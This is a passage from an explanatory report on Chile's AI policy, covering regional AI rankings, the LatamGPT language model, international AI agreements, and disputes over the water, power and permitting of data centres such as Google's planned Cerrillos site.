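A team in Santiago may think first of the things Chile measures and does well, which could bias its choice of subindicators in Chile's favor. Chile leads by 3 points, so choosing a few of the 126 subindicators differently could plausibly change the order. Invented figures are very unlikely because so many people were involved.

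### A ranking from outside the region

An AI readiness ranking from the Swiss business school IMD gives some independent support. IMD first published it in November 2026 with Fundação Dom Cabral, a Brazilian business school. It covers 70 economies and five factors: technology and infrastructure, governance, efficiency, workforce development, and values. Grupo AMANHÃ's *Brasil é 54° país em ranking global de prontidão para IA* (2026) gives the positions of five Latin American countries.

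| Country | ILIA 2026 score | IMD 2026 rank (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 71.4 | 45 |
| Brazil | 68.4 | 54 |
| Colombia | 56.8 | 62 |
| Argentina | 55.6 | 58 |
| Mexico | 52.0 | 63 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of Colombia and Argentina, which are 1.2 points apart in ILIA. A Brazilian school had no obvious reason to favour Chile over Brazil, so the agreement is decent evidence that Chile's first place is not just a product of CENIA's choices.

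A different index could still give a different answer. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026) found that major AI readiness and governance rankings have average correlations of only 33–47%. A country's rank can change a lot depending on what the index measures.

IMD's ranking also shows that a country can lead Latin America without ranking high globally, since Chile is in the bottom half of the 70 economies. According to Corvalán (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, the 2026 ILIA is the first to compare Latin America with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore, and Chile is significantly behind European and Asian countries in infrastructure, research and adoption. The countries covered by the 2025 edition produced 6.6% of the world's GDP but received 1.12% of global AI investment.

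### LatamGPT

LatamGPT is CENIA's attempt to give the region a language model of its own. CENIA started with Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that the American company Meta released in 2024. It then trained the model further on text from Latin America. This keeps the base model's general abilities and adds regional knowledge at a small fraction of the cost of training a new model.

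The team gathered more than eight terabytes of text, mostly in Spanish and Portuguese. Contributors included universities, libraries and public bodies from Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Argentina, Peru and Uruguay. The budget of about $550,000 came mainly from CENIA and CAF, a regional development bank. The first version used Amazon's cloud. CENIA had hoped to release the model in September 2025, but President Boric presented it in February 2026, a month before he left office. He described it as an open model for developers and institutions to build on rather than a rival to ChatGPT.

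CENIA's main argument is that foreign models contain too little information about Latin America, and there is some evidence for this. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested models on cultural questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A small version of Llama 3.1 scored 76.0 on questions about Spain, 69.2 on Spanish-speaking Latin America and 65.9 on Brazil, each in the local language. Mistral-large, a much bigger French model, scored 87.6, 85.4 and 84.3.

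These results also support the critics' case. The gap between Spain and Spanish-speaking Latin America fell from 6.8 points in the small model to 2.2 in the large one. If better general models keep narrowing this gap, the region may get most of what it wants by waiting for them.

The same paper's results table has a row for LatamGPT, but it is blank. Few other independent scores exist, so it is unclear whether LatamGPT knows more about the region than the Llama model it came from, let alone the best current models. This is the most important gap in the case for LatamGPT, because a project meant to provide regional knowledge should be able to show a gain on a test of it.

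*Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared how search engines and AI assistants responded to questions about recent events in nine Latin American countries. The assistants generally drew on a less diverse set of news sources than the search engines did, and showed less domestic news to local users searching in their own language. This is a good argument for caring about who designs these systems, but a weaker one for LatamGPT, because the problem is in how assistants choose web pages, and extra training on older text would not obviously fix that.

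Supporters also hope the project will help indigenous languages, which large companies have little commercial reason to serve. So far this is mostly a plan. CENIA has worked on a translator for Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island, but the first version of LatamGPT is overwhelmingly Spanish and Portuguese. Indigenous languages have much less written text to train on, and their speakers would need a say in how others use that text.

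The argument that building the model develops local skills is stronger. People who have collected and cleaned a large body of text and trained a model of this size can use that experience elsewhere, even if nobody uses the model. The same money would have bought very little in a commercial AI laboratory.

Critics say the budget is far too small and that a model built on Llama is not independent. On the budget, CENIA can fairly reply that it was never trying to match ChatGPT. Depending on Llama is less dangerous than relying on a company's online service, because Meta cannot take back a model that others have already downloaded. But CENIA inherits Llama's flaws and needs someone else to release the next base model.

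The criticism that LatamGPT is obsolete is harder to answer. Its base model was more than 18 months old when Boric presented it, and much better open models have appeared since. The text collection should last longer than the model, because CENIA can use it to train a newer one. However, CENIA obtained the data through agreements with their owners, which the 2026 ILIA describes as a limit on scale, according to TeleSemana. The index favors rules that meet the needs of research, and Chile's deputies faced the same issue when they rejected the copyright exception.

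LatamGPT is also no longer the only model of its kind. The Wikidata paper includes PatagonIA, from the Chilean engineering institute ISCI and the company WideLabs. Chile is clearly among the region's most active countries in building such models, but it has not yet shown that they are better for Latin American users.

### The Santiago Declaration and other agreements

Chile has been quick to host and sign international agreements on AI. In October 2023, Chile, UNESCO and CAF brought ministers and officials from the region to Santiago. About 20 governments, including Brazil and Uruguay, signed the Santiago Declaration. They agreed to promote ethical AI in line with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and to form a working group to prepare an intergovernmental council on AI for the region. The declaration is not binding.

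Uruguay hosted the next meeting in Montevideo in October 2024, where governments adopted another declaration and a road map for cooperation. Officials have kept talking through these meetings, but the council does not appear to function as a decision-making body. ECLAC has a separate ministerial conference on digital matters, whose aim in December 2026 was for the region to capture some of the value of AI rather than merely use it, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026).

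Chile's position in wider talks is good but not unique:

- OECD principles (2019): Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru adopted these at the start, as Chile did.
- Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (2020): Chile founded this trade agreement with New Zealand and Singapore, and South Korea joined later. The members agree to try to promote ethical frameworks for AI. This is the clearest case of Chile acting before its neighbours.
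- Bletchley Declaration (2023): Chile and Brazil were the only Latin American countries to sign this statement at the first AI safety summit, in Britain. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause serious harm and agreed to cooperate on the risks.

Costa Rica has arguably had a more important role than Chile at the UN. With Spain, it led the 2025 negotiations that created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on how to govern AI.

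None of these agreements requires Chile to pass a law with risk tiers. Chile gained contacts and a reputation from them, and signing them required little of it. They are better evidence that Chile is active in diplomacy than that it influences how companies build AI.

### Geneva and Washington

Chile's stance on domestic regulation changed in 2026, but its foreign contacts were probably not the main cause. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, attended a UN forum on AI governance in Geneva in early July with representatives of more than 100 countries, according to T13. The ministry announced its new AI bill in August. The forum came early enough to have influenced the decision, but there is no evidence that it did.

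Lincolao's delegation visited Washington in September, with stops at NASA and the White House, to learn about other countries' standards, governance and use of AI (Corvalán, 2026, *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca*). The government had already turned away from Boric's bill by then, so the trip can't explain that change, but it may have shaped details of the substitute amendment that followed in December.

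There is no sign that Chile has withdrawn from any of its earlier international commitments. It has little reason to, since they are loose enough to fit either Boric's bill or Kast's. Lincolao seems more interested in Chile's place in the industry. At the launch of the 2026 index, she said the government was studying how the country could use its minerals and mining experience to enter the semiconductor supply chain, and admitted that Chile should have started earlier.

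## Data centres, water and the plan to host computing

Chile had 198 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity in late 2024, according to MinCiencia's *National Data Centers Plan*, and Boric's government expected the industry to triple in five years. Water use set off the public dispute over data centres, but new centres with air cooling use very little water, so electricity is probably the tighter limit now. It is also unclear how much Chile benefits, since a data centre employs few people and local researchers have no automatic right to use its computers.

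### Why a data centre uses water

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. In evaporative cooling, water absorbs that heat and some of it evaporates in a tower. Each litre that evaporates removes about 0.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, and the operator has to replace it. Air cooling, which works more like a large air conditioner, needs almost no water but usually uses more electricity. According to the ministry's plan, centres that rely on constant evaporation use an average of 1.8 litres per kWh, while some Chilean centres use only 0.2.

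### Google's planned centre in Cerrillos

In July 2019 Google applied, through Dataluna, to build a US$200 million data centre in Cerrillos, in the southwest of Santiago. Groundwater from three wells would have cooled the servers. Google used a "declaration", a shorter environmental review only for projects without significant impacts. Residents asked for a formal public consultation in August, but the Environmental Assessment Service rejected the request as late, according to the court judgment on the project (Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, 2024).

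The state water authority restricted new rights to the aquifer under Cerrillos from 2005 and banned them in 2019. Google could still plan to pump there because it had bought existing rights and moved them to the site. On 31 January 2020 the authority told the environmental agency that Google had not ruled out a significant impact, and mentioned a projected 60-centimetre fall in water levels.

The agency asked for a clarification, and within a week the authority softened its position. Ríos Ríos (2020), its regional director, replied that the earlier owners had probably been using this water already, because there was no record of them paying the fee Chile charges for unused water rights. If so, Google's pumping would change nothing. The argument is reasonable, but he admitted he had no field data to confirm it, and he called Google's groundwater information deficient. A regional commission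 approved the centre on 24 February, at a session where it backed three projects in 50 minutes, according to La Tercera's *Google Chile*.

Residents and the municipality went to the Environmental Court. In February 2022 Google proposed switching to air cooling, and the agency decided the change needed no review. The municipality and 13 of the 14 residents then withdrew, according to Climate Case Chart. The remaining resident, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, continued the case and partly won on 26 February 2024.

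Google's company argued that the complaint about water was out of date. The court disagreed, because the agency's decision on cooling had not changed the original permit. Chile had been short of water for more than a decade, and the judges held that an aquifer this vulnerable needed a worst-case assessment that included climate change, even though no rule explicitly required one. They also found that the water authority had contradicted itself. In 2019 it said that owning water rights did not excuse a company from assessing its impact, but in 2020 it relied on those rights to suggest that there was no impact.

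The court annulled part of the permit and suspended the rest until the agency redid the assessment. It found that Google and the agencies had not adequately ruled out damage to the aquifer, but it did not find that the centre would cause any.

In September 2024 Google announced a complete redesign of its Santiago data centre (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google to halt data centre project in Santiago to address environmental concerns*, 2024). The new version uses air instead of water for cooling (Belaich, *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*, 2026). In October 2026 the environmental agency let the project go ahead without an impact assessment (Godoy, *Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental autoriza la construcción de un nuevo centro*, 2026). Google would still need its other permits.

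The campaign has continued, with different objections. In November the residents' group Mosacat complained to the regional council about noise, heat and the risk of diesel from backup generators reaching the aquifer, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026). A serious leak seems unlikely, because Google's original filing included leak sensors, double-walled pipes and barriers against spills. But the consequences could be severe, because drinking-water companies have wells in the same aquifer.

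### What 169 litres a second means

Press reports said that the centre would use 169 litres of water a second, and the water authority's letter confirms that Google planned to use this much. It had rights to 228. At 169 litres a second, a day's pumping comes to:

169 × 86,400 seconds = 14.6 million litres

If a person in Santiago uses about 170 litres a day at home, this would supply some 86,000 people, roughly the population of Cerrillos.

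Google's model of the aquifer used a maximum flow of 169 litres a second, or 14.6 million litres a day, and its data centre would almost certainly have used much less on average. At 1.8 litres per kWh, a centre would have to draw about 338 MW around the clock to use that much water, far more than the 198 MW of all Chile's data centres together. Google's centre never opened, so it has used no water.

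According to Zuñiga Barroso (2024), in *Impacto ambiental de la industria digital data center*, Google's filing never stated how much water the centre would consume in operation, so it is understandable that residents quoted the maximum.

### The residents' case and the companies' case

Residents have a good case on drought and disclosure. The authorities had already granted rights to more water than the aquifer could sustain, and people in Cerrillos had to work out the project's effects from documents the company wrote.

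They also doubt the benefits. A data centre directly employs between 10 and 100 people, a ministry adviser said, according to the minutes of the plan's monitoring committee (MinCiencia, *Acta 2° Sesión Comité Multiactor*, 2025). The Cerrillos filing listed 50 permanent workers, or US$4 million of investment per job. At the committee's first meeting, Mosacat said that specialists often come from abroad, and the trade association Chile Data Centers replied that Chile has too few trained people (MinCiencia, *Acta 1° Sesión Comité Multiactor*, 2025).

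The association mainly argues that new centres have a low impact because they use air cooling and less energy. This is largely right about water. Basoalto, who runs the Chilean branch of the data centre company Equinix, also argues that the industry's worldwide water use, 306,600 million litres a year, is a small share of the world's water. This is less persuasive, because a small share of the world's water can still be too much for one aquifer.

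Data centre companies also bring investment and can buy solar and wind power, which Chile has in abundance. The ministry's plan cites a consultancy's estimate that cloud computing supported 695,000 jobs and 6.2% of GDP in 2023. But most of those benefits presumably come from using the cloud, which a Chilean company can do by renting servers in Brazil. Local data centres do offer faster connections and some security if foreign capacity runs short.

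### The National Data Centre Plan

Boric's government published the plan in December 2024 to attract investment, spread data centres beyond Santiago and reduce their environmental impact. It has nine measures, including a map of suitable sites, a guide to permits, training, and "AI campuses" in regions with plenty of renewable energy. The first campus is planned for Antofagasta, in the northern desert. In the short term, the government still expected to steer centres to suitable sites around Santiago.

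The investment forecasts are rough. The plan counts 30 projects worth US$4.1 billion up to 2028, but 14 were at an early stage. In the same month, InvestChile, the state's investment agency, forecast that investment up to 2030 would come to US$1.7 billion (*Data centers in Chile project US$1.7 billion in investment by 2030*, 2024).

The plan sets no binding limits on water or electricity. Its main environmental measure is a "clean production agreement", in which companies volunteer to meet targets on water, energy and emissions. In September 2025 the ministry and the industry were still negotiating the agreement, and officials would not tell the committee which points were in dispute. The deadline for the technical criteria for environmental reviews had moved from August to December. The clearest binding element was a set of standard contract terms for public bodies that buy data centre services.

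### How much water Chile's centres use

Nobody appears to publish a national total for data centres' water and energy use. The plan's committee was supposed to collect this data, but its 2025 minutes contain no national figure, and the study that would provide a baseline for the voluntary agreement had not started by September of that year.

The best public figures are the maximums that companies declared for environmental review. Zuñiga Barroso collected them from 22 filings in the Santiago region, and they vary widely.

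| Data centre | Declared maximum (litres a day) | Permanent workers |
|---|---|---|
| Google, PARAM II | 4,380,000 | 208 |
| SONDA | 613,213 | 56 |
| Amazon, Padre Hurtado | 299,900 | 25 |
| Entel, Pudahuel | 5,000 | None on site |
| Data Center Chile 2 | 333 | 50 |

Without Cerrillos, the declared figures add up to about 15.2 million litres a day, close to Google's maximum for Cerrillos alone. This total is probably higher than actual use, because the figures for two Amazon centres, almost 3 million litres each, seem to include the capacity of storage tanks. Two filings gave no figure, though.

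Capacity gives another rough estimate. If all 198 MW ran constantly, the centres would use about 8.6 million litres of water a day at 1.8 litres per kWh, or about 1 million at 0.2. Even the highest of these totals is only about what 90,000 people use at home, in a region of more than seven million. Data centres are therefore a small part of Santiago's water problem, though one large centre with its own wells could still affect its neighbours.

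### Did new rules exempt data centres from review?

A project in Chile needs environmental review only if it meets one of the triggers in the law and its regulations, and none is specific to data centres. Most data centres that entered review did so because of the diesel stored for their generators. The threshold used to be 80 tonnes of flammable substances. For example, SEA, the environmental agency, had to review an Ascenty data centre because it would store 663 tonnes.

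Boric's government raised the fuel threshold to 1,000 tonnes and changed the rules on power lines, according to *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* (Roa Núñez, 2026). Both changes matter for the original Cerrillos project, which had 872 tonnes of diesel and also needed review because of its electrical connection. The average centre in Zuñiga Barroso's study stored 539,000 litres, or about 460 tonnes, less than half the new threshold.

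In August 2026 civil society groups asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile, arguing that the government had tailored the changes to data centres. This is plausible because the government was courting the industry at the time, but the effect on data centres does not by itself prove the motive.

Diesel was an odd trigger for reviewing water use, since a centre that used a lot of water but stored little fuel could avoid review even under the old rules. But the reviews forced companies to publish the figures in the table above, and a centre that skips review does not have to file them. The ministry was also writing technical criteria for a review process that many centres would no longer enter. Marina Otero, a researcher on the plan's committee, proposed giving data centres their own category in the review system, which would be a better solution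 because the government could then set thresholds for water and electricity directly.

### Does air cooling move the problem to the grid?

Reducing a data centre's water use raises its electricity use to some extent. Matías Pinto, the consultant who worked on the criteria, told the committee that cooling takes 30% to 40% of a data centre's energy and that water-based systems are more energy-efficient. For example, a centre with evaporative cooling that draws 30 MW and uses 1.8 litres of water per kWh would need about 1.3 million litres a day. If air cooling increased its electricity use by 10%, the centre would save nearly all of that water but draw an extra 3 MW.

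This seems a good exchange for Santiago's aquifer, especially if the extra power is solar or wind, which use hardly any water. But the servers themselves burden the grid more than their cooling does, whichever type they use. *Data centers en Chile* (Montano, 2026) describes projects of up to 100 MW, about half of Chile's total data-centre capacity in 2024. Water stress and saturated substations in Santiago have already held back six projects, according to El Dínamo's *La batalla por los data centers* (2026).

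The experts El Dínamo consulted want companies to build in the north or south instead. The north has excellent sunshine but even less water, a concern Mosacat has raised about Antofagasta. A centre there would make much more sense with air cooling or a closed circuit that reuses its water than with evaporative towers. Mosacat also wants the authorities to assess a data centre together with any power plant built to supply it, which is sensible because separate reviews can miss their combined effect.

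### Do Chilean researchers get access?

Not automatically. A foreign company's centre in Santiago sells computing to customers, and a university there pays like anyone else.

In the plan, the government proposed agreements with companies to reserve part of their capacity for research. The model was astronomy, where Chilean scientists get 10% of the observing time at foreign telescopes in the country. By September 2025 the ministry had included this idea in the design of the Antofagasta campus and reported no signed agreement.

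Chile had more bargaining power with the telescopes than it has with data centres, because few places have skies as good as the Atacama's, while many countries can offer a technology company cheap power. The state could still ask for computing time in return for public land or help with grid connections, but it would have to ask before a company commits to a site.

Public funding is a more direct way to give researchers access to computing, because it doesn't depend on foreign companies building in Chile. In November 2024 the development agency Corfo used lithium revenue to offer up to US$7 million per project for a national AI supercomputer, according to Mediabanco (2024). This funding could cover up to 80% of a project's costs, according to UNCTAD's *Investment Policy Monitor*.

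### Puente Alto and the Kast government

Kast's government does not seem to have abandoned Boric's plan. Chile's contact point added it to an OECD database in May 2026, as *National Data Centers Plan (PDATA)* (2026). The government also considered a tax break for technology firms but has postponed it. In *Los errores del diputado Karlezi sobre el proyecto de IA*, an opinion piece against a new project, Lavín (2026) accuses the government of speeding up data centres across the country. The decision on Cerrillos fits that description, but the agency made it under rules that Boric's government had changed.

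The new project is in Bajos de Mena, a social housing area in Puente Alto, in southeast Santiago. *Construcción de data center en Bajos de Mena pone en alerta* (Morel, 2026) reports that in November the mayor, Matías Toledo, wrote to the environmental agency to ask whether the centre would affect residents' health. The municipality wants a full impact study. Pier Karlezi, a libertarian deputy, defends the project for its jobs and revenue, but Lavín replies that the promised benefits are unrealistic.

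The municipality alone has limited power to stop the centre. Every business needs a municipal licence, but getting one depends mainly on whether local planning rules allow that use of the land. The housing ministry classes data centres as infrastructure, which is allowed in urban areas unless the local plan expressly prohibits it.
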